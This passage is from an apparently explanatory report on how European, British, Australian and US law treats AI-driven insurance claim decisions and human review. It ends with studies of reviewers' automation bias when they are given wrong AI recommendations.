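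The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Customers would then usually be unable to get the explanation they had a right to.

The ruling most closely matches cases where an insurer buys fraud scores from an outside company. If the insurer refuses nearly every claim with a high score, the scoring company may itself have made an automated decision about the claimant. It would then need its own exception, probably not the one for contracts, because it has no contract with the claimant. The score has a smaller role if the insurer uses it only to choose which claims to investigate and decides those claims on what it finds.

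### An audit agent's recommendation under Article 22

Suppose an audit agent at a European insurer recommends refusing a claim, and a claims professional reads the agent's summary and approves the refusal. If the insurer's professionals accept almost every such recommendation, the claimant could argue that the recommendation is itself the decision, as the score was in SCHUFA.

The insurer would have a reasonable defence. The court's reasoning concerned three separate parties, where the company that knew the method didn't make the final decision. An insurer that runs its own agents holds both the trace and the claim file, so it can explain the refusal and the claimant doesn't have to pursue another company. The ruling doesn't settle whether a recommendation inside one company can count as a separate decision.

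The claimant may not need SCHUFA, though, because they could make the simpler argument that the professional's approval was a token gesture, which would make the insurer's final refusal solely automated. Either argument would rely on much the same evidence: what the professional read, how long they spent, whether they could change the result, and how often they did.

A low override rate alone wouldn't prove the claimant's case, but the insurer would be in a much better position if its professionals opened the policy and the claim form before agreeing. A professional who saw only the summary would struggle to show that they had considered all the relevant data.

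If the insurer lost this argument, the refusal could still be lawful, but the insurer would have to show that an exception applied. If it relied on the contract or consent, it would also have to show that the claimant could obtain a human review. The reviewer should do more than reread the audit agent's summary.

### Germany's special rule for insurance

German law treats payments and refusals differently. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, translated in activeMind.legal's *§ 37 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, adds an exception that lets software decide alone when services are provided under an insurance contract, if the decision fulfils the person's request.

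In the earlier example of 1,000 food claims, the software reduced 100 payments and proposed to pay 841 claims in full. Under section 37, a German insurer could let the software pay all 841 without a person's involvement. The insurer couldn't use this exception for the 159 proposed refusals and reductions, because a customer who asks for €250 and receives €180 hasn't had their request fulfilled.

This doesn't mean that a person must decide all 159. Section 37 adds to the exceptions for contracts and consent, so the insurer could still try to rely on one of those and offer a human review on request. Automatic payment is easy to justify under German law, while the legal basis for automatic refusal is less certain. This resembles the view that software may pay claims but only people may refuse them, though German law doesn't go that far.

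The wording also helps people who claim against someone else's policy. A driver whose car is hit by another motorist has no contract with that motorist's insurer, so the contract exception doesn't obviously cover a decision about the driver's claim. Section 37 does cover the decision if the insurer pays the claim in full.

A second part of section 37 lets software apply binding rules on what doctors can charge when it processes medical bills, even if the insurer then pays less than the customer requested. The customer must still be able to obtain human intervention. This allows some automatic reductions where a fixed fee schedule leaves little room for judgement.

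Software decides half of Allianz's German pet claims without human involvement. Those decisions could fit the exception for fulfilled requests if the software pays the full amount claimed. If it also reduces or refuses claims, Allianz would need another exception for any of those decisions that affect customers enough to fall under Article 22.

The German insurers' association, GDV, argues in a position paper that Article 22's exceptions are too restrictive for mass-market insurance. It would replace the ban with other protections, including openness about automated decisions and more detailed information for customers who ask. GDV represents the companies that would save money, but its proposal addresses a real inconsistency, since an insurer can have trouble justifying a fast automatic decision that many customers would welcome.

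### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The change would let insurers use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. That would remove the main objection to treating automation as necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

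National governments appeared to have removed the change from an early draft of their joint position, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though the German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

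The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a draft from two parliamentary committees that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Negotiations between the institutions can start only once Parliament has agreed its position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Insurers have to follow the existing Article 22 until the institutions agree on a new text.

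### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. In January 2026, the official British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) still marked them as not yet in force. By September, *Automated individual decision-making*, a page on the legal reference site Eduverse, listed them as having replaced the old article.

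Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability. The act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count.

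The British data protection regulator says in its AI guidance, written for the old Article 22, that reviewers should take an active part, weigh the software's recommendation against all available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. They shouldn't apply recommendations as a matter of routine. By that standard, a professional who spends 30 seconds on a summary would probably not be meaningfully involved, while one who reads the claim and the policy probably would be.

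The consequences of failing the test depend on the data. For an ordinary food or flight delay claim, British insurers no longer need an exception to let software decide. If the decision is significant, they must tell the customer about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A cautious insurer could offer these safeguards to everyone, and would then rarely need to prove that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

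Solely automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still face stricter rules. Without explicit consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the processing must serve a substantial public interest. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, administering an insurance claim can meet the public interest requirement, subject to conditions. An insurer might therefore be able to let software decide a medical travel claim, but it would have much more to justify than with a claim for a lost suitcase.

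### The British rules on handling claims

The FCA's rules focus on how insurers treat customers. An insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly, give reasonable guidance and information about progress, not reject a claim unreasonably, and pay promptly once it has agreed a settlement. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

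None of these rules requires a person to make the decision to refuse a claim. An insurer that refused valid claims without good reason would break the rules whether its staff or its software made the decisions. For example, compensation for motorists whose insurers underpaid them for stolen or written-off cars depended on whether the deductions were fair.

The rules also limit how long an insurer can leave a claim waiting for a reviewer. Under the Insurance Act 2015, insurers must pay valid claims within a reasonable time, which includes a reasonable time to investigate. A customer who loses money because of an unjustified delay may be able to claim damages.

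Under British law, claims professionals have one practical advantage over software, which is that a person who has read the file can explain why a refusal was reasonable, and the insurer can give that explanation to the ombudsman. But a well-documented automated decision could also meet the reasonableness standard, and a professional who knows only what the audit agent wrote may have little to add.

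### Australia's licensing duty and industry code

Australian insurers need a financial services licence to handle claims. The Corporations Act requires licence holders to do all things necessary to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". These requirements can conflict when an insurer automates claims. An agent that processes food claims in minutes is efficient, but it would be unfair to refuse a claim because the agent misread the weather record. The duty doesn't specify whether a person or a program should make the decision.

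The Insurance Contracts Act adds a duty of utmost good faith on both the insurer and the customer. An insurer could breach that duty by deliberately ignoring evidence of errors in its software, just as it could by ignoring evidence of careless adjusters.

Most general insurers, including Allianz Australia, have also signed the General Insurance Code of Practice. Under the 2020 code, an insurer normally has ten business days to decide a claim once it has all the information it needs and has finished its enquiries. If it refuses any part of the claim, it must give written reasons and explain how to complain. Software could easily meet the deadline and a language model could draft the letter, but making sure the stated reasons are true is harder.

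Under the code, if an insurer finalises a property claim within a month of a declared catastrophe, the customer has a year to ask for a review of whether the assessment was complete and accurate. A family that accepted AUD 180 for its spoiled food could use the review to ask for the rest. This right resembles the European right to human intervention, but it covers decisions by people as well as software, and it applies only if the customer asks.

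### What Australian regulators expect

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) has treated AI mainly as a governance issue. In October 2024 it published a review of how 23 licence holders in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice were using AI. Nearly half had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias. ASIC warned that companies were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls, and reminded them that existing duties apply whatever technology they use. It didn't ask them to have a person approve each decision.

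APRA, which supervises insurers' financial soundness, has an operational risk standard that took effect in July 2025. Insurers must generally treat claims processing as a critical operation, set limits on how much disruption they will tolerate, and plan how to keep it running. An insurer that uses AI agents therefore needs to be able to process claims if the agents or their supplier fail. Professionals who can decide claims without the agents would help, but only if the insurer had enough of them.

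ASIC and APRA jointly run the Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to insurers since March 2025. Insurers must name senior executives who are accountable for particular areas, including claims handling. This gives regulators someone to hold responsible for a badly designed process and makes it harder for a company to put all the blame on the employee who approved a summary, the danger Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*.

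### Australia's new notice duty

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, where a computer program uses that person's personal information to make the decision or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.

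The Australian wording covers software that only makes recommendations. An audit agent's summary goes straight to the professional who decides the claim, so preparing it is very likely to be "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The notice duty can therefore apply even when the professional decides the claim properly. In Europe, a claimant would have to argue that the recommendation was itself the decision or that the professional wasn't meaningfully involved.

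The duty covers favourable decisions as well as refusals, and the act gives decisions affecting a person's rights under a contract as an example. Insurers could still argue that a small food claim doesn't affect anyone significantly, but that argument would be weaker for a motor claim worth AUD 20,000.

The privacy policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help a person make. A customer can learn from the policy how an insurer generally handles claims, but not how it decided their own claim. The duty to publish this information doesn't give customers a right to human review, so a dissatisfied customer still has to use the ordinary complaints process.

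### Whether the law kept a person in Project Nemo

None of these rules required Allianz to have a claims professional decide every Nemo payout. When Allianz launched Nemo in July 2025, Australian law required it to handle food claims efficiently, honestly and fairly, which it could have tried to do with automatic payments. Article 22 wouldn't normally protect an Australian customer like Laura, whose claim is against an Australian insurer.

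Allianz had stronger legal reasons to keep people in charge of decisions in Europe, where it uses Insurance Copilot for Austrian motor claims. If a handler works through a claim and makes a real decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the insurer doesn't need to prove that automation was necessary. Keeping a professional in Nemo could make the same design easier to use in Europe later, but Allianz hasn't given that as its reason.

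The human decision in Nemo is company policy, so Allianz could change it without a change in the law. The new notice duty may make a change of policy easier to see. If Allianz's food claims meet the threshold for a significant effect, its Australian privacy policy will have to disclose whether software alone decides any of them, which its public statements about Nemo have left unclear.

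## What American law requires

American law requires a person to make some denials of health coverage, but very few other insurance decisions. A health insurer often needs a clinician to deny coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary, although software can usually approve it. Home, motor and travel insurers generally face no such rule for approvals or denials. They must investigate claims reasonably and pay what they owe, whether staff or software does the work.

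States write most American insurance law, so the details vary from one state to the next.

### Refusing a treatment

California's SB 1120 has been in force since January 1, 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an archived copy of the law, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law covers reviews before, during and after treatment. It applies to any algorithm or software tool, so an insurer can't avoid it by using fixed rules instead of AI.

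In California, health plan staff without a medical licence may approve requests, but the law is less clear about whether software may. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include approvals, but it refers back to a provision that covers only refusals and changes. The narrower reading, which would let software approve requests, makes more sense because it would be odd to let a clerk approve a scan but forbid a program to do so.

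California also sets deadlines, which stop an insurer from delaying a request until the patient gives up. Once it has the information it needs, the insurer has up to five business days to decide most requests made before or during treatment, and 72 hours for urgent ones. If it refuses, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This gives the clinician some reason to read the file first, since they may have to defend the refusal on the phone.

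The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June 11, 2026, is clearer about approvals. It lets algorithms "process and approve" requests for prior authorisation, but insurers may not use them without human review to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The clinician who refuses must consider much the same evidence as in California. Insurers must also tell the state how many requests they denied with the aid of AI, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026). The AI rules cover only prior authorisation, so they don't protect a patient whose insurer reviews the treatment only after it has been given.

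The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after June 30, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any refusal of a claim or prior authorisation request on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. The director must form their own medical opinion, and somebody else's advice can't be the only basis for the refusal, whether it comes from a nurse's note or a program's output. The law doesn't mention AI and, unlike Florida's failed bill, applies whether or not AI assisted, so it gives insurers no reason to avoid useful software.

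Iowa currently has the weakest rule of the four. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* allows AI to do the first review of a prior authorisation request but not to be the "sole basis" for refusing, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. This provision took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). It doesn't specify what else the decision must rest on.

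Stricter Iowa requirements apply to requests made from January 1, 2027. If a doctor requested the treatment, only a doctor in the same or a similar specialty may refuse it, and that doctor must sign a statement of the specific reasons. Someone else with the same qualifications must decide any appeal. The insurance commissioner may suspend a company's authority to review treatments if it repeatedly breaks the rules.

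Suppose an audit agent summarises a patient's records and recommends refusing a back operation, and a doctor approves the refusal after reading only the summary. This would break Arizona's rule against relying solely on another source. In California and Washington the insurer could argue that reading the summary counts as considering the patient's history, but the argument is weak if the summary omitted the failed physiotherapy that justified the operation. The insurer would have its best chance in Iowa before January, where it could claim that the doctor's agreement was a second basis for the decision. A regulator could reply that the doctor's agreement added nothing because everything the doctor knew about the case came from the AI.

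None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review. If a regulator suspected that an insurer was refusing claims as quickly as Cigna allegedly did, the regulator would still have to show that the clinician couldn't have considered the required evidence. In practice, the regulator would need records of which documents the clinician opened and for how long.

### Paying for a cheaper treatment

Health insurers can underpay a claim they approve by downcoding it, which means replacing the billing code with one for a simpler and cheaper service. For example, an insurer might pay for a 40-minute consultation about three chronic illnesses as a routine visit.

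Since July 1, 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record, according to Silverboard and colleagues. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 will let software flag claims for downcoding, but a person must make or review every decision to downcode.

Patients may never notice that a claim was downcoded, because downcoding often reduces only what the doctor receives. Doctors have more reason than patients to object, and more experience with billing disputes. This may be why lawmakers have addressed underpayment sooner in health insurance than in home or motor insurance.

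### The Medicare Advantage rule

Before a private Medicare Advantage plan refuses all or part of a request on medical grounds, a doctor or other suitable health professional must review the decision, according to the federal regulation as published by FindLaw. The American Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023) explains that the reviewer needs expertise in the field of medicine that the request concerns. A plan can approve a request without a clinician's review. These rules apply to coverage from January 1, 2024.

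CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained how this applies to AI in a memo to the plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Plans may use software to assist with decisions, but they must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A program that decides from a large data set, without regard to the patient's history, the doctor's recommendation or the clinical notes, doesn't comply.

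The memo's main example is a tool that predicts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. Suppose it predicts 14 days in a nursing home for a woman with a broken hip, and on day 14 she still can't stand safely. Her plan can't stop paying just because the 14 days are over. It must first reassess her condition and show that she no longer needs that level of care. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that it used nH Predict in much the way the memo forbids, though the refusals that led to their suit came before these rules.

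CMS also requires plans to publish any coverage criteria of their own and bars them from using AI to change those criteria over time. This limits systems that learn from past decisions. If a model gradually came to need more evidence of pain before it recommended an operation, the plan would be applying a standard that patients and doctors had never seen, even if a clinician signed each refusal.

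If a patient uses the fast appeal process when a plan ends nursing home or home health care, the plan must prove that its decision was correct and explain in detail why the patient no longer qualifies. An insurer whose doctor had read only a prediction would struggle to do either.

The federal government has since done less to restrict AI in health insurance. In April 2025 CMS announced that it would not finalise its proposed AI "guardrails" on fair access to services in Medicare Advantage (CMS, 2025). It has also hired technology companies to use AI on some prior authorisation requests in traditional Medicare, in a six-state pilot. According to KFF, federal rules for Medicaid managed care require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to decide refusals but don't mention AI.

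### Patients whom the state laws miss

Most Americans with employer health insurance are in self-insured plans. The employer pays the claims from its own money and often hires an insurance company only to administer the plan. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance law. KFF says ERISA would probably also override state rules on using AI to review these plans' claims.

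Two neighbours in Phoenix could therefore carry cards with the same insurer's logo but have different legal protection. If one works for a small firm that buys insurance, Arizona law requires a medical director to use independent judgement before refusing her operation. That law probably doesn't apply to her neighbour if he works for a large company that pays its own claims, even if the same doctor and software handle both requests.

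ERISA, the federal law that covers most private employers' health plans, gives patients a right to a "full and fair" review of a refused claim, but the Labor Department hasn't explained what that means when an administrator uses AI. If the refusal depended on medical judgement, federal rules require the plan to consult a suitably trained health professional on appeal, and the person deciding the appeal can't simply defer to the first decision. Under these rules, patients can be sure that a health professional will be involved only if they appeal, and few do.

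Federal enforcement can fill some of the gap. One Labor Department case over bulk refusals ended in a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients, according to KFF. The fund helped people after an administrator had refused their claims, whereas the state laws try to prevent such refusals.

KFF notes that most of the state AI laws also don't clearly apply to administrative refusals, such as those based on a plan exclusion or lapsed cover.

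Some exclusions involve a medical question. Many plans exclude cosmetic surgery but cover an operation on a drooping eyelid if the eyelid blocks the patient's sight. An insurer that classified the operation as cosmetic could claim that it was applying an exclusion and needed no clinician. The patient could reply that deciding whether the eyelid blocks her sight requires medical judgement. A law that required a clinician's review whenever a refusal depended on clinical facts would settle the argument, but clinicians would have to review more claims.

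### Property claims and the duty to investigate

Iowa's new rules on who may deny coverage for treatment don't apply to medical payments under car insurance or to workers' compensation. This limit is typical, since states have written their rules on AI and coverage denials mainly for health insurance. A failed Florida bill would have covered other kinds of insurance too.

People with home and motor claims are protected mainly by older, more general laws against unfair claims practices. Nearly every state has one, and many follow a model act from the NAIC, the regulators' association. The model act prohibits insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation, misrepresenting what a policy covers, or failing to try in good faith to settle claims they clearly owe. It also requires them to explain any refusal promptly and accurately.

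These laws regulate the quality of the investigation and let the insurer choose who carries it out. In the case of the split dishwasher hose, suppose an agent sees dark boards in a photograph, infers a slow leak and recommends refusing the claim. A reasonable insurer would probably ask the plumber about the hose or send someone to look at the floor. If a claims professional approves the refusal without doing either, that approval does not improve the investigation. Software that obtained the plumber's report and weighed it properly might meet the duty without a person.

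California's regulations are more detailed. They require a thorough, fair and objective investigation, and written reasons if the insurer refuses any part of a claim. The claim file must be complete enough for an examiner to reconstruct the important events, their dates and what the insurer did. An audit agent's summary wouldn't be enough, because an examiner couldn't tell from it what the other agents had received or whether the summary was accurate. The insurer would need to keep the trace and the original documents as well.

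Automation can also make a mistake more serious in law by repeating it. Under the model act, a prohibited practice becomes a violation if the insurer consciously disregards the rules, or does it often enough to indicate a general business practice. State Farm could call many of its errors after the Los Angeles fires "file-specific", but an insurer would struggle to say that if its software had made the same error 400 times over a weekend.

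In many states, only the regulator can penalise a violation of the unfair-practices law, and it usually acts after examining a sample of files. A customer who wants compensation generally has to sue for breach of contract or bad faith.

### Adjuster licences and the exception for phones

Adjuster licensing laws may in effect require a person where they apply, since a program can't pass an exam or hold a licence, but states differ on who needs one. Texas and Florida license insurers' own staff adjusters as well as independent ones. California licenses independent adjusters but exempts insurers' employees, and some states don't license independent adjusters at all. Where an employee can refuse a claim without a licence, licensing law gives little reason to think that the employer's software needs one.

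In states that license staff adjusters, someone could argue that an insurer using software to refuse claims is adjusting them without a licence. The insurer would reply that licensing laws apply to people who work as adjusters, and that a company may use tools to decide its own claims. Lemonade's open use of automatic settlement suggests that regulators tolerate it, but doesn't show that any court has approved automatic refusals.

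Many states have dealt with the question directly for one product, insurance on phones and other portable electronics. NAIC's licensing guideline for independent adjusters defines an "automated claims adjudication system" as a preprogrammed computer system that takes a claim from data collection to "final resolution". States that adopt this wording attach conditions:

- only licensed adjusters, licensed agents or people they supervise may use the system
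- the system must comply with the state's rules on paying claims
- a licensed adjuster who is an officer of a licensed business must certify that it complies.

The exception also lets unlicensed staff collect information and enter it into the system, with up to 25 working under one licensed person. This suits companies that handle large numbers of claims for lost and broken phones through call centres, where licensing every operator would be expensive.

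The phrase "final resolution" covers refusals as well as payments. These states therefore allow something close to system-level supervision, in which a licensed person certifies the system and nobody has to approve each claim. This is easier to justify for phones than for houses, because most phone claims are small and similar, and the insurer can often replace the device within days.

The exception wouldn't cover a team of AI agents deciding kitchen floor claims, because it applies only to portable electronics. Lawmakers also wrote "preprogrammed" with fixed rules in mind. An officer can check how a fixed rule treats a cracked screen and certify the result. Because a language model can respond differently to two descriptions of the same crack, the officer would have to base the certificate on test results and renew it whenever the model changed.

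The exception shows that automatic decisions are acceptable on claims for phones, but it doesn't show that all other claims legally need a licensed person. Exempting phones implies that there was a rule to relax, but that rule was about licensing adjusters and call-centre staff, and it varies by state.

### The regulators' bulletin on AI

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF. The bulletin covers every type of insurance that states regulate and every stage of the business, including fraud detection and claims payment. It reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing law, such as the rules on unfair practices and discrimination.

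Under the bulletin, each insurer should have written policies for governing, testing and controlling its AI systems, in proportion to the risk to consumers. One factor in judging that risk is how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer with no human reviewers can therefore comply, but it should expect to need stronger controls elsewhere. If an insurer relies on its reviewers to justify lighter controls, it should expect questions about what they actually do.

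Regulators can also request test results, audits and information about outcomes for a particular system, including one that an outside company built. For an audit agent, they could usefully ask what share of known errors it reported when the insurer tested it, since a written policy could exist for years without anyone measuring this.

The NAIC then developed a set of questionnaires to help examiners make such requests, and planned a 2026 pilot with 12 states. In one part, insurers report how many AI systems they use in areas such as claims and how many of those systems affect consumers. Other parts cover governance, the details of high-risk systems and the data behind them. Common questions would let regulators compare insurers if they all count AI systems the same way. One insurer could count a team of seven agents built on one language model as a single system, while another could count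 it as seven.

### Bad faith and the claim file in court

In most states a customer can sue an insurer for handling a claim in bad faith. The customer usually has to show that the insurer refused or delayed payment without a reasonable basis. Many states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis or recklessly ignored that fact. An insurer can generally defend itself by showing that the claim was fairly debatable, even if the claim turns out to be valid.

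The damages can far exceed the original claim. Depending on the state, they may include the customer's other financial losses, compensation for distress, legal fees and punitive damages. Colorado lets a customer recover twice the unpaid benefit plus legal fees if the insurer unreasonably delayed or refused payment. For a refused food claim of $250, the legal fees would quickly become the largest cost.

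The central issue in such a case is how the insurer reached its decision. In the stage called discovery, the customer can demand documents that are relevant to the dispute and proportionate to what is at stake. The claim file has always been an obvious document to request. When the insurer uses AI, the customer might also ask for the trace, the instructions each agent received, the thresholds for flagging fraud and the records of what the human reviewer opened.

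In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, attorneys at Cohen Ziffer, a firm that represents policyholders, advise customers to seek the data that insurers used to train their AI. They argue that software designed to optimise payouts could strengthen a claim of bad faith. That argument depends on what "optimise" means. Lowering every offer by 8% because few customers complain would look terrible to a jury, but reducing duplicate payments is ordinary good management.

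Juries considered insurers' internal policies long before AI. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, a jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages after the Campbells, who were policyholders, presented evidence of a company programme to limit claim payouts. The US Supreme Court overturned the award as excessive in 2003, partly because it punished State Farm for conduct in other states that had little to do with the Campbells. A customer may therefore be able to use a company-wide AI setting as evidence, but the setting needs a clear connection to the customer's own claim.

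The trace can help either side. Suppose it shows that the agents requested the plumber's report on the dishwasher hose and flagged that it contradicted the photographs, and that a claims professional reviewed both before denying the claim. The insurer would have good evidence that it investigated reasonably. But suppose it shows that one agent concluded that the hose split suddenly, another attributed the damage to a slow leak, and the audit agent left the disagreement out of its summary. The family's lawyer could then argue that the insurer's own system found support for the claim and that the insurer ignored it.

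Insurers have some protection against broad demands for records. A judge is unlikely to order a company to hand over all its training data in a dispute about one fridge of food, though a class action covering thousands of refusals could justify a much broader order, as the document orders in the UnitedHealth case suggest. Courts can keep trade secrets confidential. Legal advice is usually privileged, but records that insurers produce in ordinary claims handling generally aren't, and a trace is likely to be one of those records.

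An insurer does better to keep traces of what its agents did. Without them, it could not show what the agents did if it had to defend its investigation, and running the same model again might give a different answer. Once an insurer can foresee a lawsuit, it must also preserve relevant records. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable. It also helps to sample the traces for errors and correct any that turn up, since the most damaging record may be one showing that the insurer knew about a fault and carried on.

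### The federal attempt to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants a national AI policy to replace many state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress failed to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget law. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the order can't override state laws by itself but may discourage states from enforcing them. The group campaigns for patients' access to care, but its legal point is conventional, because a president can't cancel a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

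After the order, the administration recommended that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws but preserve general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud, according to KFF. If Congress adopted that distinction, the rules on unfair claims practices and bad faith would probably survive, because they apply to all insurers whether or not they use AI. The health laws that regulate AI by name would be more likely to be overridden.

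In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the targeted laws as those on AI development. The draft might not have applied to a rule about who may deny coverage for an operation, because such a rule governs how insurers use AI.

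The dispute over federal attempts to override state AI laws was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, a privacy group, had contested every attempt since the previous December. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Insurers therefore still have to follow the state rules.

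State insurance laws also have some extra protection under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which keeps a federal law from displacing them unless that law specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still override the state health laws by naming them clearly. Arizona's law would be hard to cover with a ban on state AI laws, because it requires a medical director to think independently of any recommendation, whether from a program or a colleague.

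## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Some insurers have a professional decide every payout, and some laws let only a clinician refuse to cover a treatment. Both arrangements depend on people noticing when the software is wrong. In experiments, people who see AI recommendations usually make better decisions than people who work alone. But they accept many of the wrong recommendations, and on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

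No published experiment appears to have tested property or motor claims professionals checking AI recommendations. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors deciding insurance cover, benefits caseworkers, and law students reviewing court files.

### The studies closest to claims work

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts* (Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues, 2022) studied a Chilean workers' compensation insurer whose doctors decide whether an injury is work-related and therefore covered. In November 2019 the insurer added a pop-up warning at 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. The warning appeared when a doctor entered a diagnosis that the insurer had rarely covered.

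For these diagnoses, doctors had been granting cover in about 35 of every 100 cases, and the warning reduced that by 3.9. A committee at each clinic rechecks the previous day's decisions, and with the warning it reversed about two fewer per 100, a fall of 63%. The researchers count this as better decision-making. However, the committee mostly withdrew cover that doctors had granted and overturned refusals in only 0.3% of visits, so the reversal rate would rarely show whether the warning had led a doctor to refuse a valid claim. The number of workers granted cover also fell by about twice as much as the number of reversals, which suggests that about half of the extra refusals went to workers whose cover the committee would have left in place.

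Doctors with longer service presumably had less to learn from the warning than newcomers did, but they reacted to it more. They may have read it as a hint about what their employer wanted.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult questions about food stamp rules. Those without AI help got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored 76%, while those whose chatbot was 53% to 73% accurate scored 57%.

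On the questions where the researchers could make the comparison, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot reduced accuracy from 38% to about 20%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered at least 75% of these correctly, and a wrong suggestion cut that by about two-thirds.

The most encouraging study involved a task much like reviewing a claim file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt collection cases in which the debtor had not responded. Each file ran to about 55 pages, and the students had up to ten minutes to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. Half the students saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

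The students with AI help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the unaided students and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they also accepted some that unaided students avoided. In 18 files, the creditor had asked the court for more than it was entitled to. Unaided students caught 11 of these and assisted students caught 17. On six of the seven requirements, the assisted students scored slightly higher than the AI alone, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

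Those students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and plenty of time. The court's own staff spend about four minutes on a case. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

### Experiments with doctors

Medical researchers have measured automation bias most directly, by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the usual measure as how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement.

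The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest effect, which comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

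Language models can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All of them could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the doctors the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations were unaltered. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output.

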